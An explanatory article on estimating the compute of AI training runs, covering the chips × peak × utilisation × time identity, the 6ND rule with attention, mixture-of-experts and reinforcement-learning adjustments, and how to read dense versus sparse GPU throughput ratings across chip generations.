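# GPU floating-point throughput and the budgets of AI training runs

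## The quantities in a training-run budget

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. Developers use this formula to plan runs, and outside forecasters use it to make estimates about runs when developers have published little or nothing about them.

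### The chips

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating the same small calculation for millions of points on a screen, but the design also suits neural networks. The *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* from NVIDIA, the largest designer of these chips, describes a GPU as an array of processing units called "streaming multiprocessors", which fetch data from a small memory on the chip and a much larger one beside it. Most of the speed that matters for AI comes from tensor cores, special circuits inside each unit that multiply small blocks of numbers (4 by 4, for example) in one go.

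Most worked examples in this field use the H100 GPU. NVIDIA (2022) introduced it with 80 billion transistors and, in the version for large servers, 132 streaming multiprocessors and 80 gigabytes of memory. Although it is called a graphics processing unit, only four of the 132 multiprocessors can draw graphics. Faster chips have come out since, but analysts still use the H100 as a standard of comparison. For example, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the size of the largest data centres in H100-equivalents.

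### What the chips compute

A large language model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic steps that turns text into a prediction. The steps use stored numbers called parameters (or weights), and training is the process of finding good values for them. Current models have billions of parameters, and the largest have far more. The text enters as tokens, short chunks such as a word or part of a word. The number of parameters and the number of tokens largely determine how much arithmetic a training run needs.

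Pretraining is the long first stage. The model receives an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. A formula called the loss function measures how wrong the prediction was. The software then works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would change the loss. It adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) identifies the core bottlenecks as the forward pass, which produces the prediction and its loss, and the backward pass, which produces the gradients.

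Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model generates attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem, and a scoring procedure marks them. The software then adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The chips therefore have to generate the attempts ("rollouts") as well as compute the parameter updates.

### Why one kind of operation dominates

Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, such as the parameters of a typical neural network layer. To compute one output, the chip multiplies each input by a corresponding parameter and adds up the results. Doing this for every output and for a batch of tokens at once amounts to multiplying two matrices.

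NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts the operations needed to multiply a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns. The result has M × N entries, and each entry needs K multiplications, each followed by an addition, so the whole product takes 2 × M × N × K operations. When M, N and K are all 8,192, that is about 1.1 trillion operations, which an H100 at its full rated speed would finish in a little over a millisecond.

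The backward pass through the layer takes two more matrix products of the same size, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs and one for the gradient with respect to its parameters. A layer therefore requires three large matrix multiplications per batch, and its other computation is small by comparison. Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025), in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training*, counted operations for three sizes of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, and found that matrix products made up more than 99% of the total in each. Other operations made up about 0.3% of the total for the 70-billion-parameter version.

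A count of operations is a usable unit for two reasons. The model's design determines the sizes of the matrices, so anyone who knows the design can calculate the total before running anything. Chip makers also rate their products on the same operation, so the amount a model needs and the speed a chip offers are in matching units.

Matrix products take up a smaller share of a chip's time than of its operations. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) profiled a layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the V100, a GPU two generations older than the H100. Matrix products accounted for 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The chip spent the rest of the time on steps with hardly any arithmetic, mostly moving numbers in and out of memory. Xue and colleagues give a figure above 99% for time too, but their times are almost exactly inversely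 proportional to each device's rated speed, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured. Software has improved since 2020, so the exact split shouldn't carry over to current chips, but the gap between arithmetic and time remains, and a budget needs a separate term for it.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate, just as litres measure an amount of water and litres per minute measure how fast it flows. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the two quantities as a stock and a flow, terms from system dynamics.

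Any comparison of figures depends on two counting conventions. The first is how to count a multiply-add, the step that makes up a matrix product. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring tools count it as one operation because chips execute it as a single instruction. Chip specifications usually count it as two, and Epoch AI does the same. Taking a model's operation count from one convention and a chip's speed from the other produces an error of a factor of two. The second convention is to count a FLOP the same way however many bits the numbers have. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) states this explicitly, and Epoch AI's database makes no correction for precision, even though a chip performs low-precision operations faster.

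Sources use "FLOPS" both for an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations, and for a rate, in operations per second. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) aims to use "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOPs" for the amount, and notes that many papers, especially in computer vision, use both spellings for the amount. NVIDIA's guide to matrix multiplication uses "FLOPS" for an amount, while its H100 product page uses "teraFLOPS" for a rate. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) uses "FLOPs" in both senses within a few lines. Writing FLOP for amounts and FLOP/s for rates removes the ambiguity. When a source doesn't do this, the size of the number generally shows which is meant, since a single modern chip runs at around 10^15 FLOP/s, whereas a large training run adds up to 10^24 FLOP or more.

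Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which measures an amount of computation, although its name sounds like a rate. It is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^20.

### The budget identity

With these units the whole budget fits on one line:

**training compute = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × seconds**

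Peak throughput is the highest rate, in FLOP/s, that a chip's specification allows. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes to useful arithmetic for the model. Multiplying the number of chips by peak throughput and utilisation gives the cluster's actual speed, and multiplying that speed by the run's duration in seconds gives the total useful arithmetic in FLOP.

Consider​ing a run on 1,000 H100s for 30 days, this example assumes 40% utilisation, in line with the 38–43% that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on H100s. Each H100 has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. This is half the number on NVIDIA's product page, which assumes structured sparsity.

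1,000 × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × (30 × 86,400 s) ≈ 1.0e24 FLOP

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer would need close to 100,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in 30 days at the same utilisation.

Because the identity is a plain product, any four of its terms fix the remaining one. Suppose that a planned model needs 2.0e24 FLOP, twice the amount in the example:

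| Unknown | What is already fixed, besides the 2.0e24 FLOP | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation | about 59 days |
| Number of chips | H100s at 40% utilisation, 30 days | about 1,950 |
| Utilisation | 2,000 H100s, 40 days | about 29% |
| Peak throughput | 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation, 30 days | about 1.9e15 FLOP/s per chip, nearly twice an H100 |

A developer normally has a certain number of chips and a deadline, and solves for training compute. It reads the peak from the specification, measures utilisation in short trial runs, and calculates the compute available, which limits the size of the model and the amount of text. A developer that has already chosen a model solves for time instead. *DES-LOC* (2025) writes the identity in that form, dividing the required FLOP by utilisation, chip speed and number of chips. The 2021 Megatron-LM paper made the same calculation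 for 3,072 A100s, the generation of GPU before the H100, and estimated that training would take 84 days at a measured 163e12 FLOP/s per chip.

University researchers tend to start with a few chips and a model they'd like to train, and want to know how long training will take. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training on academic hardware, first estimates this by dividing the number of operations by the chips' rated speed. It notes that this assumes 100% utilisation, which is unrealistic, and then measures real training steps.

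An outside forecaster estimates training compute from the chips used and a guess at the run's duration. Sometimes that guess is good. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its database handles missing values, multiplies that figure by the chip's peak of 125e12 FLOP/s, an assumed utilisation of 0.3 and the seconds in a day to get 8.1e21 FLOP. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to estimate both the hardware and the duration from second-hand reports alone.

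Because these quantities are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. If a forecaster knows that a run used exactly 1,000 H100s, but only that it took between 60 and 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, the estimate ranges from 1.5e24 to 5.1e24 FLOP, a factor of more than three.

The terms of the identity are not independent. Doubling the number of chips halves the time only if utilisation stays the same, and the extra communication between chips in a larger cluster can lower it. Utilisation must also be averaged over the same period as the time in the identity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining in steady operation but 18% once the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts. Multiplying the steady figure by the full length of that run, including restarts, would overstate its training compute by about a sixth,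 and by more if the chips also stood idle between restarts.

The same identity holds for reinforcement learning, usually with lower utilisation. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, and *RPEG* (2026), on the training of reasoning models, assumes that most of this time is spent moving parameters and stored intermediate results through memory, and little of it on arithmetic. The chips that update the model may also have to wait for finished attempts. The Beam report notes this dependence for its own later training stage. A month of reinforcement learning can therefore contain much less arithmetic than a month of pretraining on the same cluster.

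Epoch AI counts a model's training compute as the operations that went into its final version, including those used to train any earlier model the developer built it from. It records fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) separately. The figure excludes abandoned attempts and small experiments, so a developer's total compute use can be much larger than the training compute of the model it releases.

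The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Forecasters track training compute because models with more of it have so far tended to perform better, and because outsiders can often estimate it when the developer has published nothing else. But compute is only an input to capability. Epoch AI notes that it predicts benchmark scores fairly well within one family of models and less well between models that differ in design, data or training method, so two runs of 1.0e24 FLOP can produce models of quite different ability.

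## Counting the operations a model needs

An outsider can estimate the training compute of a language model from the number of parameters and the number of tokens it trains on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most people still use:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

People often shorten this to 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A text that the model goes through twice counts twice toward D.

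### Where the six comes from

Each parameter takes 2 FLOP per token in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4 because it has twice as many matrix products. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives these counts for a single matrix and then for a whole transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

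A hypothetical model has 70 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. It is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token, as Llama 3.1 405B does.

6 × 70e9 × 15e12 = 6.3e24 FLOP

The rule ignores the arithmetic of updating the parameters, because the update happens only once per batch. With a batch of 1.5 million tokens, the forward and backward passes take 9 million FLOP per parameter, and the update takes a few dozen at most.

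The 6ND rule also assumes that the model uses each parameter exactly once per token, which isn't true of every network. Many image models apply the same small set of parameters at thousands of positions, so the rule greatly undercounts their operations. Epoch AI recommends counting connections instead of parameters in such cases. The rule overcounts operations for embedding tables, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because they may hold many parameters but looking up a row takes no arithmetic. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for the original 2017 transformer is 7.0e18 FLOP. The 6ND rule, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6e18, mostly because 29% of those parameters are in embedding tables. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N in their estimates. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the tables make up a few percent of the total at most, so including them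 makes little difference.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared the 6ND rule with a fuller count for six transformers with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. Published figures for a single model can still differ by more than that. For DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, 6ND gives 5.0e23 FLOP, the original publication gave 5.76e23, and Hoffmann et al. calculated 6.3e23. A forecaster comparing two models should therefore use the same counting method for both.

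### The attention term

Attention is the step in which a transformer relates each token to the other tokens in its context, the stretch of text it can process at once. The 6ND rule includes the parts of this step that use parameters, but it omits the comparison between tokens because that multiplies numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from another, without using parameters.

Each layer makes two such products. It first scores every pair of tokens for relevance, then uses the scores to mix information from across the context. Per token, each product takes 2 × width × context length, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Together they take 4 × width × context length in the forward pass, and three times that once the backward pass is included. Over the whole model, the extra arithmetic per token is:

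**12 × layers × width × context length**

Suppose the hypothetical model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 8,192 tokens. Attention then adds 6.4e10 FLOP per token to the 4.2e11 from the 6ND rule, an increase of about 15%. Over 15 trillion tokens, this adds 9.7e23 FLOP and brings the total to about 7.3e24.

That figure assumes the software computes every pair. A language model learning to predict the next token mustn't see later tokens, so the software masks them, and the average token attends to only about half the context. Code that skips the masked positions halves that work, which reduces the addition to just under 8% and the total to about 6.8e24. Kaplan and colleagues' attention term, tripled to cover training, equals the halved addition.

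As a shortcut for the full version, How To Scale Your Model estimates the share that attention adds as the context length divided by eight times the width. For the example this gives 12.5% instead of 15%, because the shortcut is based on layers with more parameters for their width. Eighty such layers would hold about 86 billion parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues could drop the attention term because most of their models had a context of 1,024 tokens. The term grows in proportion to context length, and in the 70-billion-parameter example it exceeds the rest of the arithmetic at around 53,000 tokens. If the developer trained on the last 500 billion tokens with a context of 131,072, attention in that stage alone would take up to 5.2e23 FLOP, about 8% of the 6ND figure for the entire run. An analyst who knows that the context length changed during training should calculate the term separately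 for each stage.

### From a compute budget to a model size

The same 6.3e24 FLOP could train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mostly into model size. According to their fits, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer after training more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. At each budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest loss, because smaller models ended with a higher loss and larger ones used up the budget before they had trained on enough text. The best size and the best number of tokens both rose roughly with the square root of the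 budget, so doubling the model size required doubling the data.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it during a run, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so losses measured partway through a run were worse than those of a shorter run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues think this helped bias the earlier result towards larger models.

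"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its conclusion with Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb, and it can be used to calculate a model size from a compute budget. If a model with N parameters trains on D = 20N tokens, training compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so a budget of C FLOP gives N = √(C/120). The 1.0e24 FLOP that 1,000 H100s supply in 30 days at 40% utilisation would suit a model of about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. A budget of 6.3e24 FLOP would suit about 229 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens.

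The figure of 20 is less certain than its wide use suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways, which gave 20, 20 and 27 tokens per parameter for a model of 1 billion parameters, and 21, 27 and 94 for a model of 1 trillion. The third method fits a single equation for the loss, and the paper reports a confidence interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent from that fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputes the reported confidence intervals. The finding that data should grow about as fast as model size is better supported than any particular ratio at today's budgets, which are far larger than those of the experiments.

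Developers have also moved away from the ratio on purpose. It minimises the training loss for a given training budget, but leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained, to get a small model that is cheap to run. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, advises developers to choose the largest model whose running cost they can accept and train it on as many tokens as they can.

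The hypothetical model follows this approach, training on 214 tokens per parameter. Running a model takes only the forward pass, so each token requires 1.4e11 FLOP with 70 billion parameters and 4.6e11 with 229 billion. After processing about 20 trillion tokens for users, the smaller model would have saved as much arithmetic, compared with the larger one, as its training run used. Whether the smaller model is the better choice depends on how much worse it is and how many people use it.

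Researchers still use the old ratio of 20 tokens per parameter for models that nobody plans to serve. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026), for example, compared number formats by training a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. For a commercial model, a forecaster can no longer estimate size from a compute budget without some idea of the token ratio. Raising the ratio from 20 to 200 shrinks the model that fits a given budget by a factor of about 3.2.

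### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, has several alternative versions of some of its layers, called experts. For each token, a small routing network selects a few experts and leaves the rest unused. The model can therefore store many more parameters than it uses for any one token, and the operation count depends on the parameters it uses, called active parameters.

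Take a model with 400 billion parameters in total and 40 billion active, again trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 40e9 × 15e12 = 3.6e24 FLOP

The mixture-of-experts model needs fewer operations than the dense model with 70 billion parameters, although it is nearly six times larger. Using its total parameter count in the formula would give 3.6e25 operations, ten times too many.

If the developer publishes only the number of experts, multiplying the total parameter count by the fraction of experts in use gives too low an active count, because every token also passes through the attention layers and other shared parts. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters has 16 billion shared ones and 128 experts of 3 billion each (added up over all layers), with 8 experts chosen per token. The active count is 16 + 8 × 3 = 40 billion. Multiplying 400 billion by 8/128 would give 25 billion and understate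 the compute by more than a third.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter doesn't transfer directly to mixture-of-experts models. Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from dense transformers, whose total and active parameter counts are equal, so it doesn't specify which count to multiply by 20 when they differ.

### Reinforcement learning

The operations in reinforcement learning come mainly from generating tokens and training on them. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6. The count includes generating every attempt, even those the developer then discards.

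*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the model writes several attempts of a given length for each prompt and an update then uses all the tokens in them. If the 70-billion-parameter model works through 10 million prompts, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 1.6 trillion tokens.

| Part of the count | Calculation | FLOP |
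|---|---|---|
| Generating all attempts | 2 × 70e9 × 1.6e12 | 2.2e23 |
| Training on all of them | 6 × 70e9 × 1.6e12 | 6.7e23 |
| Total | 8 × 70e9 × 1.6e12 | 9.0e23 |
| Total if three quarters are discarded before training | (2 + 6 × 0.25) × 70e9 × 1.6e12 | 3.9e23 |

The full version equals 14% of the 6.3e24 FLOP spent on pretraining. Discarding attempts lowers the total here but raises the compute for each token the model trains on from 8 to 14 FLOP per parameter. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with other training by converting its compute into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter, a token that the model generates and then trains on equals one and a third ordinary training tokens.

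Scoring the attempts can add more operations. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts scoring separately from generation and updates, because a neural network that judges the answers uses compute too. A judge as large as the model, reading every attempt once, would add another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some methods replace the judge with an external check, such as running tests on a program the model wrote. Slow checks can take up most of the training time, even though they add nothing to the model's own operation count.

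It is hard to establish how large this stage is in practice. The most specific public claim concerns Composer 1.5, a model from the code editor company Cursor. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor said that the model's post-training (all training after pretraining) took more compute than pretraining its base model, and that the company had scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1. This is a company's claim reported secondhand, and it gives ratios rather than FLOP. The effect of a twentyfold increase also depends on how much compute the earlier stage used. If that was 1% of pretraining compute, the new stage takes 20%, and if it was 10%, the new stage takes twice as much as pretraining.

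Other evidence indicates that compute for reinforcement learning is growing, but is less clear about how much. Kourabi and Patel (2026), industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, report that AI developers are concentrating on scaling it up. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers a possible reason. It tested different ways of dividing fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning for four model sizes. With small budgets, nearly all the compute was best spent on pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieved little from a weak starting point. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. These experiments were research-scale, so they can't establish the share for a frontier run. Epoch AI calls the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

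So a forecaster has to use a wide range. For the hypothetical dense model, a small reinforcement-learning stage would leave the total close to 6.3e24 FLOP, while one on the scale Cursor claims would raise it above 1.2e25. Reinforcement learning's share of compute also differs from its share of chip time, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning (1–10% in their appendix), against 15–35% for pretraining.

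### Errors that change the count

Most mistakes with the 6ND rule involve a wrong number in the right formula. Each of these starts from one of the models above:

| Error | Correct count | Count with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Using total instead of active parameters | 3.6e24 | 3.6e25 |
| Omitting repeated passes (5 trillion distinct tokens, each seen three times) | 6.3e24 | 2.1e24 |
| Counting each multiply-add as one operation | 6.3e24 | 3.2e24 |
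| Including a recomputed forward pass | 6.3e24 | 8.4e24 |

Repeated passes through the data can make an operation count too low or too high. Some developers report the size of the dataset, while others report the number of tokens processed, which already includes the repeats. Epoch AI multiplies the dataset size by the number of epochs, or full passes. This is correct when the reported figure is the dataset size, but it counts the repeats twice when the figure is tokens processed.

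Recomputation saves memory during training. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates that storing all of them would take about 84 terabytes for a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, at 4 million tokens per batch, which is more than the memory of 1,000 H100s. Developers therefore discard some or all of these results and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the chips perform 8 instead of 6. The extra operations take time, but they result from limited memory and don't belong in the model's training compute, because two developers who train the same model on the same data should get the same figure even if only one of them has to recompute.

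Epoch AI found that profilers, programs that count operations as a model runs, can overcount or undercount, and that some ignore operations they don't support. Comparing a profiler's count with 6ND is a quick check. A count near half of 6ND suggests that the profiler treats a multiply-add as one operation, and a count about a third above 6ND suggests recomputation.

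## Reading a chip's peak throughput

Calculating training time from an operation count requires the speed of the chips, and chip makers publish several speeds for the same chip. NVIDIA's product page lists eight rates for the main version of the H100, from 34 to 3,958 teraFLOP/s (one teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). The rates differ in the number format, which sets how many bits store each number, and in which circuits do the arithmetic. Developers commonly train in BF16, a 16-bit format. The right peak for BF16 is the 989 teraFLOP/s used in the earlier examples, but the page lists 1,979. A reader can check which figure to use by calculating the peak from the hardware.

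### Rebuilding the figure from the hardware

A tensor core multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third. For 4-by-4 matrices, this takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP. The first tensor cores, in the V100, each did this once per clock cycle, the chip's basic time step. Each tensor core in the H100 handles larger blocks and completes 512 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers, or 1,024 FLOP. The four tensor cores in each streaming multiprocessor together complete 4,096 FLOP per cycle.

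The H100 for large servers has 132 multiprocessors, and its tensor cores run at up to 1.83 GHz, or 1.83 billion cycles per second:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83e9 ≈ 989e12 FLOP/s

The A100 has 108 multiprocessors, each doing half as much per cycle, and a top clock rate of 1.41 GHz:

108 × 2,048 × 1.41e9 ≈ 312e12 FLOP/s

The H100 is therefore about 3.2 times as fast in the same format. A factor of 2 comes from the redesigned tensor cores, 1.3 from the faster clock and 1.22 from the additional multiprocessors.

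In its 2022 announcement, NVIDIA said the H100's peak throughput was about six times the A100's. This figure compares 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100, whose tensor cores don't support the 8-bit format, FP8. Using FP8 accounts for a factor of two, because an H100 tensor core does twice as many operations per cycle when each number has half as many bits. The H100's FP8 peak is 1,979 teraFLOP/s. The sixfold figure applies to a training run only if the developer can train in FP8.

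The calculation uses the number of multiprocessors enabled in the chip as sold. The full H100 design has 144, but NVIDIA enables only 132 in the server version, so using 144 would give 1,079 teraFLOP/s, which is 9% too high. The calculation also uses the maximum clock rate. A chip that reaches its power limit runs more slowly, which lowers its measured utilisation.

### Sparse ratings

The 1,979 TFLOPS in the BF16 row is the peak rate with structured sparsity, where at least two of every four neighbouring values in one of the matrices are zero. The tensor core skips the zeros and finishes in half the time, and NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. In its 2022 announcement, NVIDIA calls the result "effective" TFLOPS. Parameters in ordinary training don't follow this pattern, so the relevant peak for a training run is the dense rate, which is for ordinary matrix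 arithmetic. For 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, the sparse figure would give 2.1e24 FLOP instead of 1.0e24.

The product page lists 989 in the row for TF32, a format that developers use as a faster substitute for 32-bit arithmetic. That figure also assumes sparsity, and the dense TF32 rate is about 495. Anyone who mistakes 989 for the sparse BF16 figure and halves it gets half the correct dense BF16 rate.

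The words "dense" and "sparse" have a second, unrelated meaning for models. Researchers call mixture-of-experts models sparse, but that doesn't mean the chip's sparse rate applies to them. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran three dense models and one mixture-of-experts model on an H100 NVL, another version of the chip. They used that version's dense rate of 835 teraFLOP/s as the peak for all four.

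The advertised peak for a whole system can assume both sparsity and a smaller number format. NVIDIA's 2022 announcement describes 256 H100s as supplying "one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute" (10^18 FLOP/s). The figure is correct, since 256 × 3,958e12 ≈ 1.0e18. In dense BF16, the same chips peak at 2.5e17 FLOP/s, a quarter of the advertised figure.

Halving the sparse figure gives the dense one for the H100 but not for every chip. NVIDIA rates each GPU in its newer GB300 at 20,000 teraFLOP/s sparse and 15,000 dense in the 4-bit format FP4. Amazon's sparse BF16 rating for its Trainium2 chip is nearly four times the dense one. A figure that the maker labels as dense is safer to use.

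### Versions of the same chip

"H100" covers several products. The SXM version is a module for NVIDIA's own server boards, while the PCIe version is a card for a standard slot. The NVL is also a card, with more memory. The last column of the table is again based on 1,000 chips running for 30 days at 40% utilisation.

| Version | Multiprocessors | Dense BF16 (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum power (W) | Training compute (FLOP) |
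|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 132 | 989 | 3.35 | 700 | 1.0e24 |
| H100 NVL | 132 | 835 | 3.9 | 400 | 8.7e23 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 756 | 2.0 | 350 | 7.8e23 |

The NVL has as many multiprocessors as the SXM, so its lower rating implies a slower clock, about 1.54 GHz by the same formula. That fits its much lower power limit. If a developer says only that it used H100s, a forecaster who assumes the SXM version could overstate the peak by up to 31%. SXM is usually the better guess for a large training cluster because it has faster connections between chips.

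The earliest H100 documents have slightly different numbers. NVIDIA's 2022 announcement gave preliminary dense estimates of 1,000 teraFLOP/s for the SXM version, which was 1% too high, and 800 for the PCIe version, which was 6% too high. The estimate for FP32, the standard 32-bit format, was too low, at 60 instead of 67. An early edition of NVIDIA's architecture whitepaper also labels its performance table as preliminary. Errors this small hardly affect a training budget, but they help to trace where a number came from. For example, a figure of exactly 1,000 teraFLOP/s for the H100 in a database probably came from a launch document.

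A rack's name can also overstate how many GPUs a training run used. NVIDIA names its GB300 NVL72 rack after the 72 GPUs in it. The company's largest entry in a recent round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that times standard training jobs, used 160 of these racks, which would mean 11,520 GPUs. But Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German news report on the results, lists 10,240 for that entry, or 64 per rack.

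### Tensor and vector rates

Each H100 multiprocessor also has 128 ordinary arithmetic units, often called vector units because they apply one instruction to a row of numbers. Each does one multiply-add per cycle in FP32. These units can run at a slightly higher clock rate, 1.98 GHz, than the tensor cores:

132 × 128 × 2 × 1.98e9 ≈ 67e12 FLOP/s

This matches the FP32 entry on the product page. The vector units are twice as fast in 16-bit formats, at about 134 teraFLOP/s, but still less than a seventh as fast as the tensor cores.

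General lists of graphics cards often give the FP32 rate first, because it matters for games and much scientific software. Using it for the example run would give 6.9e22 FLOP, about a fifteenth of the right answer. The mistake is easy to notice when the training speed has been measured, because an H100 doing 400 teraFLOP/s of useful arithmetic would have an impossible utilisation of about 600% against the FP32 figure. GPUs older than the V100 have no tensor cores, so the vector rate is the right one for them.

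### Chip generations in late 2026

The next table gives each chip's dense ratings in teraFLOP/s. "None" means the tensor cores or their equivalent don't support the format, and a dash means there is no firm figure.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum power (W) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 SXM | 312 | none | none | 2.0 | 400 | Superseded, still in use |
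| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none | 3.35 | 700 | Superseded, in wide use |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8 | 1,200 | In large-scale use |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8 | 1,400 | In large-scale use |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 22 | – | First systems running |
| Google TPU7x | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 7.4 | – | In large-scale use |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | none | 2.9 | – | In large-scale use |
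| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 4.9 | – | Launched December 2025 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,100 | 8 | 1,400 | In use |

Many of these ratings are rounded. Makers also revise them between announcement and delivery, as NVIDIA did with the H100, so anyone budgeting with a recent chip should check the current datasheet. The ratings in the Rubin row are the most likely to change.

A GB200 or GB300 module combines two GPUs with a general-purpose processor, and the table counts each GPU separately. NVIDIA also sells the GPUs without that processor, as the B200 and B300. Their BF16 and FP8 ratings are about 10% lower, at around 2,250 and 4,500 teraFLOP/s. The newer GB300 has a higher FP4 rate than the GB200 but the same BF16 and FP8 rates.

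A chip's advertised peak can be much higher than the figure needed for a training budget. For Rubin, NVIDIA advertises 50 petaFLOP/s, or 50,000 teraFLOP/s, in NVIDIA's own version of FP4. That is about 50 times the H100's dense BF16 rate, but most of the difference comes from the number format. In BF16, Rubin's rate is about four times the H100's. The 50-petaFLOP/s figure is also for inference, which means running a finished model. For training in FP4, NVIDIA rates Rubin at 35 petaFLOP/s.

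The latest MLPerf results give some evidence of which chips are running. Besides NVIDIA's 10,240 GB300s, Hardwareluxx lists entries with 8,192 of Google's TPU7x chips, 1,024 Rubin chips and 128 MI355X chips from AMD. NVIDIA (2026) also published inference results for a Rubin rack in November. An entry shows that working systems exist, but not how many the maker has delivered.

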